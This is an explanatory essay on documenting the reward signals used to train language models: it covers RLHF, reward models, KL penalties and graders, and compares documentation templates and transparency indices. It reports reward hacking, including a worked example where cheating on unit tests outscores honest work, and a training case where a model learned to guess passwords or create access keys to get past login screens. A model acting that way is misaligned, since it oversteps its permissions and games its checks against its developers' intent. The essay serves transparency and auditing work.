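# Reward disclosure: how model documentation could record what AI models are trained to do

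## How models are trained by reward, and the documents that describe them

Reward disclosure is a proposed kind of documentation for AI models. It would record the scores that a developer used in training to make some outputs more likely and others less likely, along with the data and judgements behind those scores. No agreed standard exists. The nearest published template is the Reward Report, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022 for systems trained by reinforcement learning. In this family of methods, a system tries different actions, and a score called the reward determines which ones it will take more often.

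Developers use these methods on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies normally publish a document about the model with each major release, but readers usually cannot tell from it what behaviour earned the model its reward. For example, the section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one paragraph on reinforcement learning. OpenAI explains there that its models learn to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but the section names no score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary from the same day, lists "our grading during reinforcement learning" among the places where the company made alignment improvements, but does not describe the grading.

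What a fuller description would have to cover depends on how training works, stage by stage.

### From predicting text to collecting preferences

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue any passage but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training.

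Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects conversations with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The textbook author Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training that developers usually leave the user's messages out of the training calculation, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. The amount of data used at this stage has grown fast, from about 300 million tokens for the open model Tülu 3 in 2024 to about 20 billion for Olmo 3 about a year later.

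A demonstration gives the model one good answer to copy, but it doesn't show which of two decent answers is better, and for a poem or an explanation there may be no correct answer. Preference data provide this comparison. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Lambert's example is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The first answer is that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the second is that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the dataset records it as chosen and the second as rejected.

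Developers collect comparisons because people can judge between two answers long before they can write the better one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of the same course. The way a developer collects them affects what they contain. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to choose one answer over the other, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena let users declare a tie. Paid annotators also work from pages of written instructions on how to rank answers, which outsiders normally don't see. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. The document later disappeared from public view, and Lambert recovered a copy.

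### Fitting a reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model produces, which is far more scores than annotators could supply. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each prompt and answer pair.

The usual link between those numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

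P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model scores the scattering answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that an annotator would choose the scattering answer about 82% of the time.

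Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives the quantity to minimise for each pair as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, it equals 0.20 if the annotator picked the scattering answer and 1.70 if the annotator picked the vague one, so it is much larger when a choice contradicts the current scores than when it confirms them.

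The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 82 percent. If a developer reports that its model earned an average reward of 7.3, readers therefore learn nothing from that number unless the developer also gives the scores of some other answers for comparison.

The standard formula also ignores how strongly an annotator preferred one response to the other. To keep that information, Meta added a margin to the formula when it trained Llama 2, so that the rewards for a pair rated 5 and 2 had to differ more than those for a pair rated 4 and 3. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains. Two developers could therefore derive different rewards from the same preference data.

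A larger difficulty is that the single number combines many factors. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology, culture and the interface in use. He also observes that developers train a reward model to classify preferences accurately, which is a different aim from producing a good assistant. A reward model's accuracy is useful to know, but even a high figure doesn't show which of these factors the score mostly depends on.

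### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Once the reward model is trained, the developer has the language model answer a large set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle then repeats. No person needs to look at the new answers, because the reward model applies what it learned from the annotators' judgements.

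The reward model is an approximation, and a language model under enough pressure can find answers that score well without being good. Earning reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. One common protection is to penalise the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning. In words, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. In the symbols Lambert uses:

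J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. E is an average over prompts and π's answers. The KL divergence D_KL measures how far π's answers have drifted from π_ref's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, averaged over π's answers. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this drift.

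The choice of β can matter as much as the reward. If the sky question has only two possible answers, with rewards 2.0 and 0.5, and the reference model gives each half the time, the objective is maximized when the trained model gives the higher-reward answer with probability σ(1.5/β). That probability is 57 percent at β = 5, 82 percent at β = 1, and 95 percent at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 the vague answer practically disappears. The preference data and the reward model are the same in every case. In this example, the trained model reproduces the annotators' division of opinion at β = 1, and at lower values it gives the answer most of them preferred nearly every time.

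Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the language model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring answers. The reward model's scores still influence what the language model learns, but a record that covered only the reinforcement learning stage would omit this.

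### Other sources of reward

Developers first did this kind of training with reward models built from human preferences, and they have since added several other kinds of score.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against unit tests. Some instructions about form are just as easy to check. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters only, which a few lines of code can check. Developers can use such checks directly as reward, or use them to build preference pairs without paying annotators. Training then depends on the quality of the check rather than on an annotator's taste. Weak unit tests will reward code that passes them even if it does nothing else properly.

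Developers also train models to predict correctness, an approach that falls between the reward model and the automatic check. An outcome reward model, a fairly niche tool, learns from solutions that are each labelled by whether the final answer is right. Lambert notes that this training does not capture errors in the reasoning that leads to the answer. A process reward model learns from labels on the individual steps. A developer using either tool might write that it rewards sound reasoning, although only the step labels contain any judgement of the reasoning.

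Graders are language models that read an output, often with a written rubric, and return a score. OpenAI's HealthBench, which is a test and not a training reward, scores medical answers against lists of criteria. OpenAI warns that longer answers have more chances to meet these criteria, so on the version for clinicians it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. A developer who used a similar rubric as a reward without the correction would train the model to write long answers. An outsider who had the rubric but didn't know about the correction could not predict whether the model would learn to do this.

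Users also supply reward. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and recorded their choice, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which provide a single bit per answer. These signals come from real use by the people the product serves, but they measure what pleased someone at that moment, which is narrower than what helped them.

In AI feedback, a language model takes the annotator's place. The developer gives it two answers and a written principle, and asks which answer fits the principle better. The principles can come from a behaviour specification, a published text on how the developer wants its models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Developers can also use a specification in training in other ways. OpenAI writes that it teaches Astra to understand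 the Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples of how the principles apply. This could mean supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both, so it does not establish that any reward depended on the Model Spec.

### A mixture of signals

Production models learn from many of these signals at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists reinforcement learning data and human-preference data, and mentions reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback". It also lists reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data for reinforcement learning. The training data includes user interactions, but the card does not indicate whether they served as reward. It also does not specify the reward or weight for any of these signals.

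Anthropic describes the variety in more detail in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Crowd workers select the answers they prefer. The model also trained in many environments, each a task with its own tools and scoring rule. These include mathematics, coding tasks with many steps, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and conversations meant to instil good conduct. Some rewards come from language-model graders and others from fixed rules.

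Each signal in such a mixture has its own data, scope (the tasks it applies to) and weight. Weight can mean either how much the signal counts in the score for one task or how large a share of training that task takes up. Both affect what the model learns, but a list that only names the signals includes neither.

OpenAI states in the Astra card that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but readers can't tell from this whether the rewards favour honest work. In an invented example, a coding task gives a reward of 1 when the tests pass. Honest work passes 30 percent of the time, cheating always passes, and a monitor catches one cheat in four. If 0.5 is subtracted for each cheat caught, the average reward is 0.3 for honest work and 0.875 for cheating. The penalty has to exceed 2.8 before honest work has the higher average. A developer with a penalty of 0.5 and another with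 a penalty of 3 could both truthfully write that they penalise cheating, although only the second developer's rewards would favour honest work.

### The documents and their readers

Model Cards and Datasheets are two of the three kinds of document that currently describe models and their data. A Model Card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short structured report on a trained model, covering matters such as its intended uses and how well it performs in tests. A Datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describes a dataset by answering a fixed series of questions about why its makers created it, what it contains and how they collected it. Both templates predate the routine use of reward training in language models.

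A system card is the longer safety and evaluation report that AI companies publish with major releases. It has no common template, and the term overlaps with "model card", which is Google DeepMind's name for its release documents. The company's index page, *Model cards*, defines them as simple, structured overviews of how a model "was designed and evaluated". A document's length is a poor guide to what it contains about reward. The Gemini 3 Pro card has eight pages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, has more than 300, but its section on training data and process covers post-training in one sentence, which says the goal is an assistant whose behaviour matches the constitution. Later chapters do examine how the model behaved during training, though.

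Readers want different things from these documents. A user may want to know whether an assistant learned from the approval of people like them, because that affects how far to trust its praise. A downstream developer, who builds a product on someone else's model, needs to know whether coding rewards relied on tests that the model could get around. Researchers want enough detail to explain or reproduce a behaviour. Auditors need statements specific enough to check against training records, and regulators need a format that lets them compare companies. A single public page could serve the user, but an auditor would need access to the scoring code and the data. A company would be unwilling to publish much of this material, and may be unable to publish some of it because, as Lambert notes, contracts with data vendors often restrict the release of preference data.

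### Intent, implementation and result

A reward disclosure is a record of the reward signals, preference data and training objectives used to train a model. The phrase "what the model is trained to do" could mean any of three things, each of which a disclosure could record.

The intent is the behaviour the developer wants. Behaviour specifications and instructions to annotators record it. The implementation is what the developer scored, what did the scoring, on which tasks and with what weight. It consists of datasets, rubrics, code and numbers such as β. The result is what the model learned. The reward formula alone does not determine this, so the evidence comes from tests and from observing the model in use.

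Existing documents give the most detail about what developers intend and how the trained models behave. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their specifications, and their system cards include many evaluations. The documents give little detail about the training in between, so a reader cannot trace a behaviour back to a cause. Lambert describes the path from specification to data to behaviour as largely unaudited, since outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions that annotators received.

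Anthropic's account of its computer-use training is unusual because it covers all three. The company wanted Claude Mythos 5.1 to complete tasks through a graphical interface. A small fraction of the tasks opened on a login screen and gave the model no suitable credentials. The scoring favoured attempts that got past the screen anyway, by guessing common passwords or, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys. Nobody at Anthropic had intended this, and a document recording only the intent would have described the training as practice in using a computer.

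To measure the result, Anthropic built new tasks that still presented a login screen but did not have the scoring flaw. The model tried to guess credentials in every trial, as did every other production Claude model in the comparison. The test shows that the habit was general, but not how much of it came from the faulty environments in this training run. To work that out, readers would need to know which earlier models had trained on the same environments, and for how long.

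## What existing documentation templates ask about training objectives

A developer who wanted to record a scoring flaw like the one in Anthropic's login tasks would need a document with a place for it. The questions in the two best-known templates, both from 2018, suit models that learn from fixed labels better than models that learn from reward. The templates' worked examples are two classifiers and two labelled datasets.

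### Model Cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record. The template is usually dated 2019 because the paper was presented at a conference that January. The paper mainly addressed uneven performance. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and customers had little documentation that could have shown them this.

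The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. ("Factors" are the groups and conditions, such as age or lighting, across which performance may vary.) A training objective fits most directly under model details, in a line for "information about training algorithms, parameters, fairness constraints or other applied approaches, and features". Mitchell and colleagues explain the neighbouring entries one by one, but not this one. They add that companies need not reveal proprietary training techniques in this section.

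Parts of a reward record could go elsewhere in the card. The entry for the model's version covers differences from earlier versions, so a developer could note a changed reward there. The section on ethical considerations includes a question about how the developers reduced risk, and the answer could mention a penalty for cheating. For classifiers, the paper recommends explaining which kinds of error the developers prioritized and why. That comes close to a statement of objectives, but it is in a section about measuring the finished model.

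The training data section is less promising. Mitchell's team accepted that a company may be unable to describe proprietary data, and in that case asked only for basic facts, such as how the data divide among groups of people. For preference data, such a breakdown would not show which answers the raters preferred.

The two example cards show why one line may have seemed enough. According to the card for a smile detector, its developers fine-tuned it with cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Anyone who also knows the labels knows what the training favoured. The card for a toxicity classifier includes the definition behind the crowdworkers' labels: a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The name of the algorithm is much less informative for a model trained by reward,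 because the same algorithm can train a model to pass unit tests or to please users, depending on what scores its outputs.

The template has no field for annotators' instructions, their pay or how often they agreed with each other. Mitchell and colleagues wanted those details in the documentation released with the dataset, and pointed readers to templates such as Datasheets.

### A Datasheet for preference data

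*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. The January 2020 revision has about fifty questions in seven groups. Suppose a developer fills in a datasheet for a preference dataset of comparisons like the sky example.

The motivation questions cover why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid for it, and they are easy to answer. The developer might write that the dataset was made to train a reward model for a chat assistant. No question covers which qualities the developer wanted annotators to prefer.

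The composition questions also fit fairly well. They cover what each record contains, how many records there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and whether each has a label, which here is the annotator's choice. A question about confidential material matters if the prompts come from users' conversations. The questions don't cover how the comparison appeared to the annotator, including which answer came first, how much of the conversation was on the screen, and whether a tie was possible. A developer could describe every field in the dataset and still leave out these details. They can affect the data, because *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that the way a screen presents options influences what people choose.

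The collection questions cover the period, the procedure, the cost, ethical review and consent. One covers who collected the data and how much they earned, but none is specifically about the instructions those people received. A developer could describe the instructions under "mechanisms or procedures", where the suggested examples are a sensor, manual curation and software. There is also no question about which model wrote the two candidate answers. If an older model wrote them, the annotators may never have seen the kinds of answer the new model will produce, and the reward model will then have to score those answers without comparable examples.

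The group of questions on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling includes an open request to describe what the developer did. How the developer handled disagreement between annotators would belong there, but the template doesn't mention it. In a hypothetical case, three annotators compare the two sky answers and two of them pick the scattering answer. If the developer keeps all three votes, the Bradley-Terry model fits them best with a score difference of about 0.69, which corresponds to a two-thirds chance of picking that answer. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the fit to this pair keeps improving as the score difference grows, so no finite difference fits best. If the developer discards split votes as noise, the pair has no effect on the reward model. In each case the developer could truthfully write that three annotators labelled every comparison. Another question in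 the group is whether the developer saved the raw data. If so, an auditor could use the individual votes to work out how the developer treated them.

The remaining groups of questions cover the dataset's uses, distribution and maintenance. One question about uses is whether there is a list of papers or systems that use the data. Such a list could connect a preference dataset to the models trained on it. The distribution questions include one about third-party restrictions, such as those in a data vendor's contract. The maintenance questions cover corrections, updates and old versions.

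Datasheets fit some rewards badly. Thumbs-up buttons produce data continuously, and Gebru and colleagues concede that fast-changing data would need different questions, such as how many instances there are per second instead of in total. A developer could write a Datasheet for a set of coding tasks, but the unit tests that check the solutions are software rather than data. A grader's scores do not exist until the model in training has written something to score.

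Gebru and colleagues tested their Datasheet questions with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread these across the other sections. Companies may be just as reluctant to fill in a section headed "reward hacking". On lawyers' advice, the researchers also asked factual questions instead of questions about compliance. They did not intend even a complete Datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

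### Data Cards and CrowdWorkSheets

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) include the missing question about instructions in a later template, *Data Cards*. They worked with 12 teams at a large technology company to write 22 cards, and sorted the recurring questions into 31 themes. One theme covers adjudication policies, such as labellers' instructions and rules for dealing with several raters. Other themes cover how people rated, labelled and checked the data, and which models have been trained on it.

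In one Data Cards case study, a research team had labelled 100,000 outlined regions in photographs with the perceived gender and age of the people in them. The team reported in its Data Card that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable, which led to a discussion of the criteria labellers had used to choose "unknown". Reporting a high rate of ties in a preference dataset could prompt similar questions.

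Pushkarna and colleagues also compared questions of different depth. Tick-box questions, such as whether the data include sensitive attributes, were easy to answer but of little use. Questions about the reasons for a decision were the hardest to answer because people had to put unspoken knowledge into words, but the answers helped readers and dataset makers assess risks. This suggests that a tick-box marked "we used human feedback" would add little to a reward disclosure.

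Annotators' identities can matter as much as their instructions. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) focuses on crowdsourced annotation and on annotators' individual and collective identities. Gebru and colleagues had mentioned labellers' native language and socioeconomic status as details that language datasets might need, but did not add a question about them.

A developer who completed all of these data documents would have described its preference data well, but readers would still not know how the developer turned that data into a reward, what other rewards it used, or how it weighted them.

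### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes documentation that starts from the training objective. Reward Reports are designed for systems that developers keep updating after release, whether or not the developers call this reinforcement learning.

Developers could instead issue a new Model Card with every update, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended. Their toxicity card covers two versions of the classifier. Version 1 performed badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better. The card shows the improvement, but the team that runs the classifier described the techniques behind it in a separate publication.

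Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why successive Model Cards would not be enough. First, the effects of a deployed system change over time, and an update can undo earlier efforts to reduce harm. Second, Model Cards leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would count against those expectations. Third, people often reach a model through an interface that stays the same while the model behind it changes. The point about expectations matters most for reward disclosure, because an auditor can compare a model's behaviour with what its designers expected only if they recorded those expectations.

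The template has 26 fields in six sections. The system details section lists names, contacts and the dates when a particular reward was in use, so a report applies to that reward as well as to the system.

The section on optimization intent is the most distinctive. Designers explain the system's goal and why they preferred a learning system to a fixed one. They then list the performance metrics, which count towards the reward, and explain why they chose them. They also list oversight metrics, such as differences in performance between demographic groups, which they monitor but do not reward, and explain why they left these out of the reward. This separation would help an auditor work out why, for example, a chatbot's answers keep getting longer. If length is part of the reward, the cause is clear. If length is only an oversight metric, some other part of the reward is probably favouring long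 answers.

The last field in that section, for known failure modes, covers earlier cases of reward hacking in the same application area and how the current system avoids them. The wording refers to past cases elsewhere, so a flaw found in a company's own training, like the one in Anthropic's login tasks, would fit better under unexpected behaviour or in the changelog.

The institutional interface section covers whose work the system takes over, whose interests it affects and how people can contest its decisions. The implementation section is the longest, with seven fields. In the reward details field, designers describe how they built the reward and, if it combines several terms, how they chose the scaling. The other six fields cover the environment, the measurement of each part of the reward, the algorithm, the data used for retraining, limitations, and engineering tricks that had a surprisingly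 strong effect. The evaluation section covers tests before and after release, and how far they support conclusions about real use.

The final section, system maintenance, has fields for how often the designers will revisit the report and which events would make them do so early. Such an event could be a metric crossing a safety threshold, or an audit demand from a group entitled to make one. The section also includes a changelog, where designers record each change, its date and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues regard this as the main difference between Reward Reports and other documentation.

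The clearest completed example describes an imagined traffic system on a California freeway. The system advises self-driving cars on lanes and speed so that traffic does not bunch up at an exit. Its reward at time t is:

r(t) = v_des − |v_des − v(t)| − α · Σ max(h_max − h_i(t), 0)

Here v_des is the desired traffic speed, 25 metres per second, and v(t) is the actual speed. The gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead is h_i(t). A gap below h_max, which is one second, reduces the reward, and the weight α is 0.1.

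A reader can work out from these numbers that even a gap of zero reduces the reward by only 0.1 per car, the same as traffic moving 0.1 metres per second below the target. The main protection against collisions is that a crash ends the simulation, so the system loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. A reader could not have learned this from a report that only named speed and following distance as the metrics.

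### The BlenderBot 3 report

The paper's example for a language model, a report on BlenderBot 3, is much less complete. Meta released this chatbot in August 2022 and planned to improve it with users' feedback. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from published material, with help from the chatbot's designers.

The performance metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with automatic classifiers for unsafe messages and hostile users. The reward details section, however, describes the reward as minimizing safety risk and does not mention the votes. It refers to two ways of judging safety but describes only one. The fields for measurement details and engineering tricks are blank. Meta had announced that it would retrain the model but had not published a schedule, and the report leaves open how the company would weigh users' data against the labels it had paid for.

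The evaluation fields are more informative. Users reacted positively to about 4% of the largest model's messages and flagged about 1% as off topic, so any training on these votes would have relied on a small and possibly unusual selection. Crowdworkers who judged a sample of the same conversations agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. When they disliked messages from a smaller version of the model, crowdworkers more often called them off topic, while users more often called them rude.

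The changelog contains no updates to BlenderBot 3 as of January 2023. Much of it describes a separate Meta model.

The blank fields have some value because they show readers that Meta had published no retraining schedule, an omission that would be easy to miss in a document without that field. The example also suggests that outsiders will struggle to complete the central fields even when a developer cooperates. It is an imperfect test of the template, because Meta did not market BlenderBot 3 as a reinforcement learning system. The paper's other examples are the traffic system, a film recommender called MovieLens and the game-playing program MuZero. None of the four covers a language model trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning, which is the case that matters most here.

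The project appears to have stalled. It began with a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and Gilbert and colleagues presented it as a workshop poster at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. A third version of the paper followed in March 2023. Gilbert and colleagues hoped that a wider community would contribute reports, but the project's website, Reward Reports, lists none. The paper itself contains four, and the project's public code repository may hold others. The website still advertises an internship, and its team page still places Lambert at the company Hugging Face, although his 2023 paper gives the Allen Institute for AI as his employer.

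### A disclosure list for human feedback

A 2023 survey of the problems of training on human feedback lists details that could point to risks if developers disclosed them. The list covers annotators and preference data in more detail than a Reward Report does, and institutions in less.

| What the developer would disclose | What this could reveal |
|---|---|
| The pretraining process and its data | Biases that come from pretraining |
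| How it selected and trained the human evaluators | Evaluators who are malicious, unrepresentative or not up to the task |
| How it chose the examples for feedback | Unrepresentative examples, too little training on hostile inputs, or deliberately corrupted data from a public application |
| The type of feedback, such as comparisons or ratings | Feedback that is too scarce or too simple |
| Quality checks and consistency between raters | Weak quality control |
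| The formula used to fit the reward model, and how it treats disagreement | A reward model that misrepresents people's preferences |
| Tests of the reward model, including deliberate attempts to make it fail | A reward model with the wrong aims |
| Tests of the trained language model, including for risky abilities such as deception | Harmful behaviour or dangerous capabilities |
| Internal and external audits | Risks that auditors have already identified |
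| Expected risks and likely failures | Whether the developer can be held to its own forecasts |
| Plans for monitoring and correcting failures | Weak protection after release |

The item on disagreement would distinguish the three ways of handling a split vote described above. An auditor would still have to check the formula against the code, because written formulas can contain mistakes. For example, Lambert and colleagues print the standard loss with the two scores in reverse order, so minimizing it would push the chosen answer's score down. The surrounding text makes their intention clear, but a company's short disclosure might not include such context.

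The paper that proposed the list acknowledges that some details could help others build dangerous systems, and suggests that developers disclose these privately to auditors. Since the list is about human feedback, it has no items for unit tests or language-model graders. It also leaves out the strength of the KL penalty.

### Releasing the reward model

Lambert and colleagues go further and call on developers to release reward models, fully or in part. Outside researchers can look for harmful behaviour in a closed chatbot by talking to it, but they can't do the same with a private reward model, even though its developer may reuse it to train the next chatbot.

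With a released reward model, researchers could run tests that no description can replace. They could reword an answer without changing its meaning and see whether the score changes, compare the scores of harmful and neutral texts, or search for odd strings of text that score very high, which a language model might discover during training. The usual evaluation measures how often the reward model agrees with preference data held back from training. In the work that Lambert and colleagues cite, agreement between people and reward models ranges from about 60 to 75 percent. An average like this can't show whether the disagreements are random or fall mainly on one group of people.

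The paper also lists many questions about any reward model, public or private. Some are about the annotators, such as whether paid workers follow their instructions or their own values, and whether repetitive labelling changes their preferences. Others are about the optimization. Reinforcement learning researchers commonly publish learning curves, which plot reward during training, but work on human feedback often reported only a final accuracy figure. With the curves, readers could check whether the language model was still improving when training stopped or had only been collecting more reward.

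Some training runs have no reward model to release. In direct preference optimization, the developer adjusts the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without training a separate reward model. Lambert and colleagues expected this to make the values in the training harder to inspect, though it might also avoid some errors that an extra training step can introduce. Developers who use verifiable rewards or graders would have to release the tests, rubrics and grader models instead.

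### The templates compared

The table below lists details that affect what a reward-trained model learns. "Own field" means a question or theme names the item, and "room" means a broader question or theme could cover it. "Data documents" marks items that Mitchell and colleagues left to a dataset's own documentation. The last column is the 2023 list for human feedback.

| Item | Model Card | Datasheet | Data Card | Reward Report | 2023 list |
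|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward measures | Room | None | None | Own field | Room |
| Scaling of reward terms | Room | None | None | Own field | None |
| Strength of the KL penalty | Room | None | None | Room | None |
| Share of training for each reward | Room | None | None | Room | None |
| Type of comparison or rating | None | Room | Room | Room | Own field |
| Annotators' instructions | Data documents | Room | Own field | Room | Room |
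| Who the annotators were | Data documents | Own field | Room | Room | Own field |
| Treatment of disagreement | Data documents | Room | Own field | Room | Own field |
| Model that wrote the candidate answers | None | Room | Room | Room | Room |
| Unit tests and graders' rubrics | Room | Room | Room | Room | None |
| Known reward hacking | Room | Room | Room | Own field | Room |
| Changes to the reward | Room | None | None | Own field | None |

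None of the templates in the table has a separate field for the strength of the KL penalty, the share of training for each reward, the model that wrote the candidate answers, or the tests and rubrics that produce automatic scores. These details matter, as the effect of β in the sky example shows. "Room" is also a weak requirement, because a developer can describe the algorithm in general terms and omit β without leaving a visible blank.

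Later work has built on the older templates. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) recommends that a model card cover model details, intended uses, factors, evaluation, risks and mitigations, but lists no separate entry for training objectives. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reproduces the original Model Card fields. It reports that Model Cards and Datasheets have each been cited more than 2,000 times, and that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, has adopted Model Cards. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes additions to Datasheets that concern security.

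*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026), which covers current AI agents, also still recommends datasheets, and its rule is that no training dataset should enter an organization's registry without one. A company that followed this rule would have to document its preference data, but not its graders' rubrics or the value of β.

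## What developers publish about reward training

Developers can publish more than the Model Cards and Datasheets templates call for, so the gaps in those templates don't show how much outsiders can learn about reward training. The broadest survey of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring project by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language or image model, on which companies build products. The Index counts anything a company has made public about its main model, including system cards, technical papers and help pages.

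### How the Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power and training methods), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. Each indicator scores either one point or zero, so a vague disclosure often scores the same as no disclosure.

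Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public material. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then clarify or correct their entries, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The scores therefore partly measure how much effort a company put into answering.

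The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer at 72 and AI21 Labs at 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses. OpenAI scored 35, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14.

The 2024 average was 58, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the 2025 average, because only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. In 2024, for example, a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised during post-training.

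Some of the decline is nonetheless real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The Brazilian magazine Exame still treated the 2025 edition as current in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026). The scores describe the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they are a baseline for newer documents but don't assess them.

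### The indicators nearest to reward training

None of the 100 indicators covers reward signals, so a company could score 100 without revealing what it rewarded its model for. One indicator's definition uses the word "reward", but it means payments to people who report security flaws. The detailed notes on energy, carbon and water mention reward models because training them uses electricity.

The table lists the nine indicators that come close, with what each requires and an example of what a company could leave out and still earn the point.

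| Indicator | What earns the point | What a company could still omit |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | The five largest sources of training data from its own products | Whether users' votes served as reward |
| Human-generated data | The five largest sources, such as an in-house team or a vendor | Whether people wrote answers or compared them |
| Instructions | What it told each of those sources to do | How it treated disagreement |
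| Data workers | Pay, main countries and labour protections | How often the workers agreed |
| Synthetic data sources | The models or other tools that generated the data | The rubrics that graders used |
| Synthetic data purpose | The main purpose of each source | How much that data counted in training |
| Training stages | A clear and complete list | The share of training in each stage |
| Training objectives | The intent, formula or measured effect of each stage | The reward |
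| Capabilities | A list of those it optimised in post-training | How it scored success |

OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero on all nine indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* and *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic got three points in the category covering data, training methods and other inputs, but they were for disclosures about where its data came from, its web crawler and its notices to users. It got none for the six data indicators in the table, or for stages or objectives. Its only point for capabilities was for publishing test results.

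The requirement for training objectives is easy to meet. The sample answer in the notes includes the sentence "RLHF aligns model outputs with human preference judgments", where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company could write this about almost any assistant without disclosing whose judgments it used, how it fitted the reward model or what value it chose for β. Yet Wan and colleagues found that only about half of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions.

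In response to the question about stages, OpenAI pointed to its announcement that it had used another "order of magnitude" of training compute, about ten times as much, in o3's reinforcement learning. The scorers found nothing substantive in this, but it does show that reinforcement learning had become a much larger part of training. This makes the lack of information about the rewards more serious.

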